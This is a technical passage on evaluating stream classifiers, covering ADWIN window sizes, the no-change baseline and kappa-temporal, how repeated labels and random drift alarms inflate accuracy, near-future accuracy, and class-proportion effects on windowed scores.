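Bifet and colleagues say that an evaluator who uses ADWIN doesn't need to choose a window size, and that the size ADWIN chooses is theoretically guaranteed to be optimal. The first claim is largely right. The evaluator still has to set the parameter δ, but δ affects ADWIN's threshold only through a logarithm. Under steady drift, making δ ten times smaller lengthens the window by about 4%, whereas a tenfold change in a fixed window size w changes the curve completely.

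The second claim goes further than the theorem, which limits false alarms and missed changes but doesn't show that the window gives the most accurate estimate. Under steady drift, the window's estimate isn't the most accurate. If the error rate rises by s per step, the averages of the older and newer halves of a window of n losses differ by s · n/2. With the error rising by 1 point per 1,000 examples and δ = 0.002, this difference first passes the threshold at n ≈ 11,000, when the estimate is already 5.5 points too low. The best fixed window for this drift has 1,470 examples, and its estimate is typically 1.3 points from the true error.

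Recovery after a drift causes a similar problem. In the previous section's example of a jump from 10% to 50% followed by a recovery, suppose ADWIN drops exactly the losses from before the jump. At 500 examples after the jump, its window contains every prediction since the drift, and their average error is 24.7%, while the true error is 13.3%. A fixed window of 1,000 gives 17.3%, and one of 100 gives 14.3%. ADWIN doesn't cut its window again because no split of the 500 losses passes the threshold. It works best when the error jumps between steady levels, but the error of a learner that adapts falls gradually after a drift.

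ADWIN also reacts only to the average loss. Suppose that 2% of the examples belong to a rare class, and the learner's recall on that class falls from 90% to zero. The overall error rises by 1.8 points, which is too little to make ADWIN cut its window after 10,000 steady losses. If the evaluator computes the rare class's recall from the same window, correct predictions from before the change will inflate it for a long time. A short fixed window may contain no examples of the rare class at all.

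When an evaluator compares two learners using ADWIN, each learner has its own window. Suppose one learner's error rose 300 examples ago and its window shrank to those 300, while the other's error stayed steady and its window holds 20,000. If the recent examples are unusually hard, the first learner looks worse partly because its estimate covers only those examples. Computing both errors over the same examples fixes this, but the evaluator must then choose a window length again.

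### What to state with a windowed error

A windowed error is hard to interpret without the window size and the scale of the stream. A paper should give w and the number of examples between known drifts, or the period that w covers if the data have dates. It should also report whether the window slides by one example or successive windows sit end to end, and whether the curve includes the incomplete windows at the start. For a fading factor, the paper should give α and the matching window size, (1 + α)/(1 − α). For ADWIN, it should give δ and plot the window length below the error, because otherwise an average of 60 losses looks as reliable as one of 20,000.

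Plotting the error with a second window size is an easy check. The timing and height of a rise in error can differ a good deal between w = 300 and w = 1,000, but a conclusion that one learner recovers faster should hold in both plots.

The most useful thing to publish is the sequence of losses, because readers can use it to compute the error for any window, fading factor or value of δ. Under the 0-1 loss, the losses for the whole electricity stream take 45,312 bits, or less than 6 kilobytes.

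## Repeated labels and high scores without learning

A learner can have a low error at every window size without learning any relation between inputs and labels. On many real streams, the next label is usually the same as the last one. In the test-then-train loop, the learner receives each label before it predicts the next one, so a rule that repeats the last label can score well while ignoring the input.

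Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, define successive labels as temporally dependent if P(yₜ, yₜ₋₁) ≠ P(yₜ) · P(yₜ₋₁), where yₜ is the label at time t. The dependence is positive when labels repeat more often than they would by chance. Daily weather is temporally dependent because one rainy day often follows another, while coin flips are independent. The dependence can exist within a single fixed concept (*Learning from Data Streams*, 2022), so repeated labels are not evidence of drift.

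In the electricity stream, the repetition comes partly from how the label is defined. A price well above its 24-hour average at 10:00 is usually still above it at 10:30, because neither the price nor the average moves far in half an hour.

### The accuracy of repeating the last label

The no-change classifier always predicts the last label it received. It is right exactly when two successive labels agree, so if the class proportions are steady, its accuracy is

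P(yₜ = yₜ₋₁) = Σ P(y = i) · P(next = i | i), with the sum over all classes i

Here P(next = i | i) is the probability that label i follows label i. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, measured these probabilities on the electricity data. DOWN follows DOWN 87% of the time, and UP follows UP 83% of the time. With DOWN making up 58% of the labels, the accuracy is

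0.58 · 0.87 + 0.42 · 0.83 = 85.3%

If the labels were independent, P(next = i | i) would equal P(y = i), and repeating the previous label would have an accuracy of 0.58² + 0.42², or 51.3%. Always predicting DOWN would have an accuracy of 58%. The transition probabilities imply that a run of DOWN lasts nearly four hours on average and a run of UP about three, so the label changes about seven times in a day of 48 records.

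Even when labels repeat, no-change can do worse than always predicting the most common class. With two classes, the two rules make the same prediction after a common label. After a rare label they differ, and no-change is more often right only if the rare label repeats more than half the time. In Ozone, a stream of daily air measurements, high-ozone days make up 3% of the data, and a high-ozone day is followed by another 11% of the time. No-change therefore reaches 94% accuracy, while always predicting a normal day reaches 97%. For streams with k classes, Bifet and colleagues give 1/k as the threshold. With three or more classes, exceeding that threshold is not sufficient, because no-change does better only if a rare label is more likely to repeat than to be followed by the most common one.

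### Learners that do worse than no-change

Souza and colleagues compared no-change with a naive Bayes learner that uses the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which monitors the learner's error rate. When the rate rises to a warning level, DDM starts storing incoming examples. If the rate rises further, DDM rebuilds the model from those examples.

| Stream | No-change accuracy | Naive Bayes with DDM |
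|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 85.33% | 81.23% |
| Forest Covertype | 95.07% | 88.04% |
| Poker-hand (MOA's copy) | 74.51% | 61.96% |

The learner that uses the inputs and adapts to change is worse on all three streams, by 4 to 13 points. Learners other than naive Bayes also do worse than no-change. In 2013, Bifet and colleagues collected 16 published accuracies on the electricity data, and only six were higher than that of no-change. One of those six came from a subset of the records. The Hoeffding tree in the CapyMOA tutorial has a cumulative error of 18.3%, compared with 14.7% for no-change.

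Some learners do better than no-change. *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts* (De Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) reports 89.80% accuracy on the electricity data for Leveraging Bagging, an ensemble of 30 Hoeffding trees that replaces its worst tree when it detects a drift. On Covertype, however, the ensemble reached 91.70%, compared with 95.06% for no-change.

The examples in a stream are not always ordered by time. Covertype describes 30-metre squares of forest in Colorado, and Souza and colleagues think the file probably lists them by location. Neighbouring squares tend to have the same type of forest, so no-change does well by predicting the previous label.

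In the Poker-hand dataset, each example is a hand of five cards, and the label is its rank, such as one pair or a flush. Each hand is dealt from a full deck, independently of the others, so the stream should have no temporal dependence. About 50% of hands contain nothing of value and about 42% contain one pair, so the no-change classifier, which predicts the previous label, has an expected accuracy of roughly 0.50² + 0.42², or 43%. Souza and colleagues found 43% on the original file but 75% on the "normalised" copy distributed on MOA's website, because that copy lists the hands in a different order. They could not explain the reordering. Any changing concept that an adaptive learner follows in this copy comes from the reordering.

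### Kappa-temporal

A common way to correct accuracy for easy guesses is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here p is the learner's accuracy and p_c is the accuracy of random guesses that use each label as often as the learner does. Kappa is 1 for a perfect learner and 0 for one that does no better than those guesses. But kappa does not correct for repeated labels. On the electricity data, the no-change classifier has a kappa of (0.853 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513), or about 70%.

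Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore use kappa-temporal, which replaces the random guesses with no-change:

κ_temporal = (p − p_nc) / (1 − p_nc)

On the electricity data, naive Bayes with DDM has a kappa-temporal of (0.8123 − 0.8533) / (1 − 0.8533), or −28%. Kappa-temporal equals 1 minus the ratio of the learner's error rate to no-change's, so −28% means that the learner made 28% more mistakes than no-change. The value is −143% on Covertype and −49% on MOA's copy of Poker-hand. Leveraging Bagging has a kappa-temporal of +30% on the electricity data.

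The symbol κ⁺ has been used for two measures. Bifet and colleagues introduced kappa-temporal in 2013 as "Kappa Plus", written κ⁺. A year later, Žliobaitė and colleagues used κ⁺ for the geometric mean of kappa and kappa-temporal, with negative values set to zero. They recommend this combined measure because neither kappa nor kappa-temporal is sufficient alone. On Ozone, a classifier that never predicts a high-ozone day has a kappa-temporal of about 50%, since the no-change classifier makes about twice as many mistakes. The first classifier's ordinary kappa is zero, so its combined measure is zero too.

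Kappa-temporal becomes erratic when the no-change baseline is nearly perfect. On KDD99, a stream of network connections in which attacks come in long bursts, no-change is right 99.9% of the time, so it makes one mistake per 1,000 predictions on average. In a 1,000-prediction window with one such mistake, a learner that makes three has a kappa-temporal of −200%. If no-change makes none, the formula divides by zero. When the combined measure is zero, it hides these swings, but also how far the learner is below the baseline.

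Souza and colleagues call kappa-temporal palliative because it mitigates a defect of the datasets without removing it. They add that it is unsuitable for methods that adapt without labels, since the no-change baseline uses labels that those methods never receive. Because no-change relies on labels, a learner with a negative kappa-temporal may still have learned something. Leveraging Bagging scores −68% on Covertype, but unlike no-change, it can classify a square of forest whose neighbours nobody has surveyed.

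### Why false drift alarms raise accuracy

Many adaptive learners restart their model when a detector signals a drift. Researchers often compare detectors by the accuracy of the learners that use them, because nobody knows when real streams drifted. Repeated labels can make a detector with many false alarms appear to be the best.

If naive Bayes restarts during a run of DOWN labels, it trains only on DOWN examples until an UP label arrives. During that time it predicts DOWN whatever the input, as the no-change classifier does. More frequent restarts make its predictions more like those of no-change, which raises its accuracy on the electricity data.

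Žliobaitė demonstrated the effect in 2013 with a predictor that ignores the inputs and predicts the most common label since its last restart. Random alarms, with a fixed probability at each step, trigger the restarts. On the electricity data, the predictor's accuracy is 58% without alarms. Accuracy rises as alarms become more frequent, and with an alarm at every step it reaches 85%, the same as the no-change classifier.

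The later experiment by Žliobaitė and colleagues is more convincing because it controls for real drift. They ran naive Bayes with DDM and with random alarms on three versions of the electricity and Covertype data:

- **The original data**, with both drift and repeated labels.
- **Labels in order, inputs shuffled within each class.** The repetition remains, but the inputs of a given class look the same throughout the stream, so the alarms have no such drift to detect.
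- **Everything shuffled**, with neither drift nor repetition.

In the first two versions of the electricity data, accuracy rose as random alarms became more frequent. In the third it fell, because each restart threw away useful data. In the second version, DDM correctly detected no drift and the learner scored the same as plain naive Bayes, while random alarms gave a higher accuracy.

De Almeida and colleagues repeated the test with Hoeffding trees on more streams. For each stream, they chose the alarm probability that worked best, which favours the random alarms. STAGGER is an artificial stream whose concept changes twice.

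| Stream | Tree without restarts | Random restarts | Restarts by DDM | No-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 79.20% | 83.23% | 85.41% | 85.33% |
| Forest Covertype | 80.31% | 86.94% | 87.35% | 95.06% |
| Poker-hand | 76.06% | 78.45% | 72.74% | 74.54% |
| STAGGER | 86.18% | 94.68% | 99.60% | 62.00% |

On Covertype, DDM is only 0.4 points better than random restarts, and on Poker-hand it is almost 6 points worse. But random restarts also help on STAGGER, where the drift is real, because they discard examples from the old concept. A gain from random restarts alone therefore doesn't show that a stream's labels repeat. The shuffled versions are needed to tell whether the gain comes from repeated labels or real drift.

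When de Almeida and colleagues replaced the drift detector in the Leveraging Bagging ensemble with random alarms, accuracy on the electricity data rose from 89.80% to 89.96%. The ensemble's lead over a single tree on this stream therefore does not depend on detecting drift. On Covertype and Poker-hand, accuracy was 4 and 8 points higher with the real detector.

Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017) saw this pattern when they tested their own detector in *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*. On the electricity, Covertype and Poker-hand streams, detectors that raised more alarms usually led to higher accuracy. Retraining from scratch every 100 examples, without a detector, came first or second in accuracy. When they made their own detector less cautious, it raised more alarms and its accuracy increased. They concluded that accuracy alone did not support a strong claim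 about the detectors.

On artificial streams with independent examples, their results are the opposite. On a version of LED with 100,000 examples, the ADWIN detector raised about 475 false alarms per run, and the Hoeffding tree's accuracy was 72.25%. CUSUM, a close relative of the Page-Hinkley test, raised no false alarms, and the tree's accuracy was 89.56%. On such streams an evaluator also knows when each drift happened and can measure the detection delay, false alarms and missed drifts directly. On a real stream, the minimum is to compare the detector with random alarms and with a no-change classifier.

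Repeated labels also affect the detectors' statistics, because most detectors treat mistakes as independent. Žliobaitė and colleagues prove that on a two-class stream with dependent labels the mistakes are dependent too, except in special cases such as equal error rates on both classes. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023) argues that the usual detection strategies cannot work on dependent data. Žliobaitė and colleagues noticed little practical harm when a test uses at least 50 observations, but they report no measurement of this. The ninefold variance that Prati and de Faria found for a frozen classifier's faded error on the electricity data suggests that the harm can be considerable.

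### A classifier that ignores the images

Neural networks can pick up the same shortcut. Researchers in online continual learning train networks on long data streams and often report "online accuracy", which is the cumulative test-then-train accuracy, usually computed in batches. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) examined this score on two chronological streams of photographs. CGLM contains 460,000 photographs from Wikimedia Commons, and the task is to identify which of 10,788 landmarks each one shows. CLOC contains 39 million photographs from Flickr, and the task is to identify which of about 700 regions each one was taken in.

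A blind classifier predicts the most common of the last k labels and never receives an image. On CGLM it works best with k = 1, which makes it the no-change classifier, and its online accuracy is 50%. Random guessing would give 0.01%. On CLOC it works best with k = 10 and its accuracy is 17%, probably because people upload several pictures from the same place at once.

Hammoud and colleagues then built OverAdapt to test whether deep learning could exploit the repetition. They took a ResNet50, a standard image network, that had already trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and froze everything except the last layer, which assigns each image a class. After each batch, the last layer takes one training step on the most recent images. If those images show one landmark, the step raises that landmark's score for the next image, whatever it shows.

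OverAdapt's online accuracy on CGLM was 82%, more than 30 percentage points above the best published method in the comparison. Its retention, meaning the final model's accuracy on held-out images from the whole period of the stream, was 5%. On CLOC, its online accuracy was 27% and its retention was 1%.

To find the cause, they separately varied which layers to train and which images to train on. Training the whole network on recent images gave almost the same result on CGLM, with 78% online accuracy and 7% retention. Training it on images drawn at random from everything seen so far gave 34% online accuracy and 42% retention. The preference for recent images was therefore the main cause. Choosing between these two methods by online accuracy would mean picking the one that had forgotten nearly every landmark.

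OverAdapt must get some information from the images, because its 82% online accuracy is far above the blind classifier's 50%. Its low retention shows only that the final model no longer recognises most past landmarks. A network that recognised only the landmarks currently appearing would also have high online accuracy and low retention.

### Near-future accuracy

Hammoud and colleagues propose testing each model further ahead in the stream. The ordinary score measures the model's accuracy on example t + 1 after it has trained on example t. Near-future accuracy uses example t + 1 + S instead, where S is a fixed gap, and averages the results as before. They set S to the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than random guessing, which gave S = 256 for CGLM and S = 16,384 for CLOC. A larger gap would also remove the repetition, but it would let the data drift more between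 training and testing.

With these gaps, the accuracy of the methods that train on recent images fell by about 70% on CGLM, while the methods that train on random past images scored about the same as before and took the lead. Much of OverAdapt's advantage therefore lasted for fewer than 256 images. With ten training steps per batch on CGLM, the best method was CosineFC, which trains on random past images and compares the direction of each image's description with a stored direction for each class. Its near-future accuracy was 38% and its retention was 77%. Hammoud and colleagues conclude from such results that retaining past information helps a network adapt.

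Part of that agreement may come from the measure itself. Near-future accuracy equals ordinary test-then-train accuracy with a label delay of exactly S examples, because the model that predicts example t + 1 + S has trained only on labels up to t. A learner cannot benefit from anything that lasts for less than S examples, whether a burst of identical labels or a real but brief change in the concept. Near-future accuracy therefore reflects only knowledge that holds for longer, which retention tests also measure.

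The earlier drift example shows how many mistakes the gap can add. In that example, a learner's error jumps from 10% to 50% and then recovers, and the drift causes 80 extra mistakes. With S = 256, the models that predict the first 256 examples after the drift haven't seen the new concept, so their error stays at 50%. That adds 0.4 · 256, or about 102 mistakes, and raises the total to 182. With S = 16,384, the total is over 6,600. A learner that recovers four times faster makes 20 extra mistakes instead of 80 under the ordinary score, and 6,574 instead of 6,634 with S = 16,384. The difference is 60 mistakes in both cases, but with the larger gap it is less than 1% of the total.

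S is also harder to choose on a stream with cycles. In the electricity data, if each label depended only on the one before, repeating an old label would be right 75% of the time across a gap of one record and 53% across a gap of nine, close to the 51% of independent labels. But Bifet and colleagues found that the correlation between labels peaks again every 48 records, because prices follow a daily rhythm. A gap of nine records removes the dependence on recent labels, but a gap of 47 would bring some dependence back, because it puts the two labels 48 records apart. Studies that choose S on different streams, or with different blind classifiers, also measure different things under the same name.

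A gap also weakens the statistical guarantee. The martingale bound on the distance between the average loss and the average conditional risk requires each loss to be known before the next model makes its prediction. With a gap of S, this holds only for predictions S + 1 steps apart, and the margin grows by a factor of √(S + 1). If the model updates after every image, a gap of S = 256 raises the 95% margin from 0.2 to 3.2 points for the 460,000 images of CGLM, and from 4.3 to 69 points for a window of 1,000 predictions. The bound is therefore almost uninformative for a windowed near-future accuracy. The actual error may be much smaller, but showing this would require further assumptions about the data.

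Online accuracy has remained in use since 2023. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) averages it over the whole stream to choose a network's settings and describes this practice as common. *From Generic to Dedicated* (2026) lists only accuracy on each task's test data and measures of forgetting as common measures in online continual learning. The list omits near-future accuracy, but one list is weak evidence about a whole field.

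### When repetition is real predictive skill

A forecaster has no reason to ignore repeated labels, although Hammoud and colleagues call the repetition spurious. For someone who knows the last label and needs to predict whether the electricity price will be UP in the next half hour, no-change is right 85% of the time, and its high score reflects a low conditional risk. Žliobaitė and colleagues state the general rule that the best prediction is the label with the highest probability given the current input and all past labels.

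They propose a simple correction for learners that output probabilities. It multiplies the learner's probability for each label i by P(next = i | last label) / P(y = i), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the learner gives an electricity record a 40% probability of UP based on its inputs, and the last label was UP. The correction multiplies 0.40 by 0.83/0.42 and 0.60 by 0.17/0.58, which gives 0.79 and 0.18. After rescaling, the probability of UP is 82%, so the prediction changes from DOWN to UP. They also propose adding the last few labels to the inputs, so that the learner can learn how to use them. Both methods clearly improved five ordinary learners on the electricity and Covertype data.

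Read (2018), in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation*, goes further, arguing that drift itself implies dependence between examples. When the time of a change is unknown, recent examples help show which concept now applies, and so help predict the next label. For example, if the property reader marks a single article on holiday homes as relevant, that suggests the purchase has happened. On this view, removing all dependence from a drifting stream would also remove the drift the learner is supposed to adapt to.

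More recent work treats dependence as a signal to learn. Giannini, D'Andrea and Della Valle (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, combine a recurrent network, which reads a sequence of recent inputs, with a method for keeping old knowledge after a drift. They write that existing stream benchmarks lack the necessary temporal correlations, so they built their own test streams. Their claim seems to conflict with the electricity benchmark, where the next label has an 85% chance of repeating the last. It makes more sense if they mean patterns more complex than repetition, like those in their artificial streams where they set each label to the most common of five successive ones.

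It is therefore a mistake to read a high score as skill at mapping inputs to labels. This matters most when the last label would not be available in practice. In PKLot, a set of parking-lot photographs, the task is to tell whether a space is free. De Almeida and colleagues found that under test-then-train evaluation the no-change classifier, which repeats the last label, was right 99.96% of the time, against 94.22% for a Hoeffding tree. But if staff recorded the true state of each space before the next prediction, the car park would not need a classifier. De Almeida and colleagues make a similar objection to Covertype, since nobody would survey each square of forest just after the model had classified it.

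If the last label is available in practice, an evaluator can measure how much the inputs add to it by giving the learner the last label as an extra input and computing its kappa-temporal. A positive value means the learner gets information from the inputs, or from older labels, that the last label alone doesn't provide. When Žliobaitė and colleagues did this on the electricity, Covertype and KDD99 streams, their learners were only about as accurate as the no-change classifier or slightly better.

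## Shifting class proportions and the score inside the window

The proportion of each label in the window also affects the score, even when successive labels are independent. Suppose a fixed spam filter has a recall of 60%, meaning that it catches 60% of spam, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it passes 95% of genuine messages. If π is the proportion of spam, then

accuracy = π · recall + (1 − π) · specificity

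With 10% spam, the filter's error is 8.5%. If a spam campaign raises the proportion to 40%, the error rises to 19%, although the filter treats each kind of message as before. With a window of w = 1,000 messages, the error curve climbs for 1,000 messages and falls again after the campaign ends, which looks like a drift followed by a recovery.

If recall and specificity stay fixed, the change in accuracy equals (recall − specificity) times the change in π, the proportion of positives. Accuracy therefore stays steady if the model is equally good on both classes, and rises without any learning if the model is better on the growing class.

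Prati and de Faria looked for an effect of class proportions on the score in the electricity data. They froze a Hoeffding tree after 20,000 records and followed its faded scores on the rest. The correlation between accuracy and the proportion of one label was 0.45. The correlations for recall and specificity were 0.11 and 0.12, within the range that unrelated series with similar fluctuations produce by chance. When the tree kept learning, the correlation for accuracy was −0.08, so the size of the effect depends on the learner as well as the stream.

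The overall error can also stay flat while the classifier gets much worse on one class. *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data* (Wang and Abraham, 2015) gives the example of a factory where 20 of every 100 products are defective. A classifier that misses 5 defects and rejects 15 good products makes 20 mistakes. If it later misses 15 defects and rejects 5 good products, it still makes 20 mistakes, but its recall on defective products has dropped from 75% to 25%.

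### Kappa and the majority-class baseline

Kappa, introduced in the previous section, uses p_c, the accuracy of random guesses, as its baseline. To find p_c, we multiply the proportion of examples in each class by the proportion of predictions for that class, then add the products. Bifet and colleagues, in their 2015 paper on evaluating stream classifiers, work through this table:

| | Predicted + | Predicted − | Total |
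|---|---|---|---|
| Actual + | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Actual − | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The accuracy is 65%. Random guesses with the same label frequencies would be right with probability 0.70 · 0.45 + 0.30 · 0.55 = 48%, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48) = 32.69%. Despite the positive kappa, the classifier is less accurate than one that always predicts +, which would be right 70% of the time.

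Bifet and colleagues therefore propose κm, which uses the accuracy p_m of a majority-class predictor as the baseline:

κm = (p − p_m) / (1 − p_m)

Here the score is (0.65 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = −16.67%, which means the learner made 16.67% more mistakes than the baseline would have made (35 instead of 30).

A learner with a negative κm can still be useful. This one correctly classifies 25 of the 30 examples in the − class, while the baseline gets none of them right. If a mistake on that class counts c times as much as one on the other, the learner's weighted error is 30 + 5c and the baseline's is 30c, so the learner does better when c exceeds 1.2.

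Kappa can also be positive for a predictor that ignores the inputs. On the electricity stream, Bifet and colleagues ran a majority-class predictor, which outputs the most common label in a sliding window of 1,000 examples. Its kappa was positive in some periods because the majority switched from one label to the other. For example, in a hypothetical evaluation window of 1,000 records, the predictor outputs DOWN for the first 500, of which 60% are DOWN, and UP for the other 500, of which 60% are UP. It is right 60% of the time. Each label makes up half of the window and half of the predictions, so p_c is 50% and kappa is 20%.

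The predictor's κm is zero throughout, because it is its own baseline. If the baseline were the best single label for this window, which is right 50% of the time, κm would also be 20%. A paper should therefore state which majority predictor it uses. With a window of one label, the baseline becomes the no-change classifier and κm becomes kappa-temporal.

### Scores that weight the classes equally

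Macro recall, also called balanced accuracy, is the unweighted average of the recalls on each class. The G-mean is their geometric mean. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of positive predictions that are right. In the spam filter example, these scores respond differently to the same campaign.

| Score | 10% spam | 40% spam |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 81.0% |
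| F1 | 58.5% | 71.6% |
| Kappa | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| κm | 15.0% | 52.5% |
| Macro recall | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| G-mean | 75.5% | 75.5% |

Accuracy falls while F1, kappa and κm rise, and only the averages over classes stay the same. *LSH-DynED* (2025) describes a learner for streams with several unbalanced classes. It reports kappa and G-mean over windows of 500 examples, and counts it as an advantage that kappa reflects shifts in the class proportions. Kappa does reflect the shift in this example, but its rise doesn't mean that the filter improved.

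The choice of score also determines whether a learner should respond to a change in class proportions. The most accurate rule picks the label with the highest p(y) · p(X | y), so it can change with the proportions, as in the earlier example of the word "terrace". The rule with the best macro recall picks the label with the highest p(X | y), which does not depend on the proportions.

This explains an apparent disagreement in recent work. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) keeps the class ratio of its artificial streams fixed, on the grounds that a change in proportions alone requires no adaptation of the model. That is right for macro recall but not for accuracy. *Inference-Time Prior Adaptation for Imbalanced Data Streams under Concept Drift* (Callies, Ntoutsi and Zimek, 2026) treats changing proportions as something a learner must handle. Its learner finds the 20 most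 similar examples among the last 1,024 and estimates the current class proportions from recent labels. A parameter θ controls how much those proportions count. With θ = 1 they count in full, as in the ordinary nearest-neighbour method, and with θ = 0 the learner treats all classes as equally common.

Callies and colleagues tested the learner with θ = 0 on artificial streams of 200,000 examples, averaging the scores over windows of 500. Where the class ratio changed, the learner was on par with two strong ensembles in G-mean but had lower accuracy. In a separate test of θ, a value of 1 gave the best accuracy and 0 generally gave the best G-mean. A ranking by either score therefore partly reflects which score each learner's settings favour.

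Weighting classes equally also makes a score noisier. If a class makes up 2% of the stream, a window of 1,000 holds about 20 of its examples. A recall of 60% then has a standard error of 11 points, which contributes 5.5 points to the standard error of a two-class macro recall. Overall accuracy would usually have a standard error of about 1 point.

### Ranking scores and what they cost

Many classifiers output a numerical score and predict the positive class when it exceeds a threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well these scores rank the examples, without using a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a window holds positives with scores 0.9 and 0.4, and negatives with scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six positive-negative pairs, only one is in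 the wrong order (the positive at 0.4 and the negative at 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%. Duplicating each negative would not change the AUC.

Prequential AUC is the AUC of the scores in a sliding window. The evaluator keeps the last n scores in a search tree, which stays sorted as new scores enter and old ones leave. The original method recomputes the AUC from scratch for each example, which takes O(n + log n) time according to *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021). That paper's own method maintains the exact AUC in O(log n) time per example, which is on the order of 10 steps instead of 1,000 for a window of 1,000. Both methods need the individual scores, whereas a faded error needs only two running sums. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) accordingly uses a sliding window for prequential AUC, although it describes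 fading factors as widely used for sequential learners. Wang and Minku (2020) extend the measure to more than two classes in *AUC estimation and concept drift detection for imbalanced data streams*.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee useful predictions. If every positive scores 0.4, every negative scores 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, AUC is 100% but recall is zero.

In test-then-train evaluation, the window also mixes scores from many models. Suppose a learner restarts halfway through the window. The old model gives positives 0.4 and negatives 0.2, and the new one gives positives 0.9 and negatives 0.6. Each model ranks its own examples perfectly, but the new negatives rank above the old positives. If the classes are equally common in both halves, the AUC is 75%. A drop in prequential AUC can therefore come from a change in the scale of the scores.

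### Windows without a rare class

If a window holds no positive examples, its recall (0/0) and AUC are undefined. When positives arrive independently with probability p, a window of W examples contains none with probability (1 − p)^W. For p = 0.1% and W = 1,000, that is 37%. Keeping this probability below δ requires a window of at least about ln(1/δ)/p examples, or 4,600 for δ = 1% at the same p. The longer window also makes the curve lag further behind the learner.

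Rare cases often come in bursts, which leaves more windows without any. Prati and de Faria examined a chronological stream of 284,807 card transactions, of which 0.173% were fraudulent, and found that more than a third of the frauds came within a minute of the previous one.

| Window size | Empty windows if frauds were independent | Empty windows observed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70.8% | 78.7% |
| 500 | 42.1% | 59.1% |
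| 1,000 | 17.7% | 38.1% |

By default, scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, replaces 0/0 with 0. Suppose a fraud detector has a recall and a specificity of 90%, so its macro recall is also 90%. When the last fraud leaves the window, scikit-learn sets recall to 0 and macro recall drops to 45%, although the detector hasn't changed. If macro recall had long been steady, the Page-Hinkley test described earlier, with a tolerance of 10 points and a threshold of 100, would raise a false alarm after about 290 steps without a fraud in the window. With independent frauds at a rate of 0.1%, three in four of these fraud-free periods last that long.

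Substituting 1 for an absent class's recall raises the macro recall to 95% and hides the gap. Another option is to average only the classes present in the window. Prati and de Faria expected this to give the smoothest curve, but it didn't do so reliably. On NSL-KDD, a set of network connections with several types of attack, the macro precision curve varied 35% more than with zeros, because the average jumps whenever a class enters or leaves the window. This option still avoids reporting a number for an absent class. Plotting a gap and the number of examples per class would show where evidence is missing.

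### Splitting a change between proportions and concept

Prati and de Faria propose monitoring recall and specificity instead of accuracy or F1. If the model and the distribution of examples within each class stay the same, neither rate depends on the class proportions. They simulated a classifier with 85% recall and 85% specificity and reduced the positive class from 50% to 5% of the stream. Over 200 runs, the average F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.36, while recall and specificity changed by less than 0.01.

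Recall over an ordinary window can still depend on the class proportions when both change within it. Suppose spam makes up 40% of the first half of a 1,000-message window and the filter's recall is 60%. In the second half, spam falls to 5% and recall to 30%. The window's recall is 57%, because 200 of its 225 spam messages come from the first half. Prati and de Faria therefore update the recall only when a positive example arrives and the specificity only when a negative one arrives, using a fading factor for each. Each estimate's memory is then measured in examples of its class instead of time steps. This avoids windows with no examples of a class, but the estimate for a rare class can depend on very old examples. With α = 0.98 and a fraud rate of 0.1%, the recall estimate has an effective memory of 99 frauds, which span about 99,000 transactions.

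To explain a change in accuracy, they split it into two parts. With Δ for a change and a subscript m for the midpoint between the old and new values, the split is

Δaccuracy = [πₘ · Δrecall + (1 − πₘ) · Δspecificity] + (recallₘ − specificityₘ) · Δπ

The bracket is the concept part and the last term is the proportions part. If the spam filter's recall falls from 60% to 50% during the campaign, its accuracy falls from 91.5% to 77.0%. The concept part is 0.25 · (−10), or −2.5 points, and the proportions part is (55% − 95%) · 0.30, or −12 points. The split depends on a convention, since the same fall in recall would have lowered accuracy by 1 point at the class proportions before the campaign and by 4 points at those during it. For a learner that keeps updating, the concept part also includes the effect of its own training.

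The formula is exact for accuracy but approximate for F1. When the positive class falls from 50% to 5%, the approximation misses 38% of the change in F1. Computing the split over many small steps and adding the results reduces the discrepancy to between 3% and 5%.

The split can also show whether an alarm from a monitor that tracks F1 came from a change in class proportions or a change in concept. With α = 0.98, the split gave the correct cause for 93% of the alarms from pure changes in proportions and 86% of those from concept changes. It can't help if the monitor raises no alarm, and after the positive class had shrunk to 5%, the monitor reacted to a later concept change in only 3% to 19% of runs.

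### False alarms after a shift in proportions

Prati and de Faria also built a detector that compares the current recall and specificity with reference values from a warm-up period. It squares each difference, divides it by its variance, and raises an alarm when the two results add up to more than a threshold. Because the detector checks at every step, a standard statistical threshold led to false alarms in 8% to 68% of stationary runs, depending on α. So they chose thresholds by simulation such that about 5% of stationary runs would have a false alarm, and tested the detectors on 200 new random seeds.

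The simulated streams had 1,000 to 3,000 examples, with a change halfway through. In some runs only the class proportions changed, and in others recall or specificity dropped by 20 points. The next table shows how much larger the share of runs with a false alarm was after a change in proportions than in stationary runs. DDM, which monitors the overall error rate, ran at its default settings and had a false alarm in 6.5% of stationary runs.

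| Detector | Extra false alarms | Detected drop in specificity | Detected drop in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and specificity, memory per class | −0.2 points | 86% | 53% |
| Recall and specificity, ordinary fading | +6.4 points | 74% | 53% |
| Concept part of the split | +5.5 points | 44% | 53% |
| DDM | +4.5 points | 93% | 41% |

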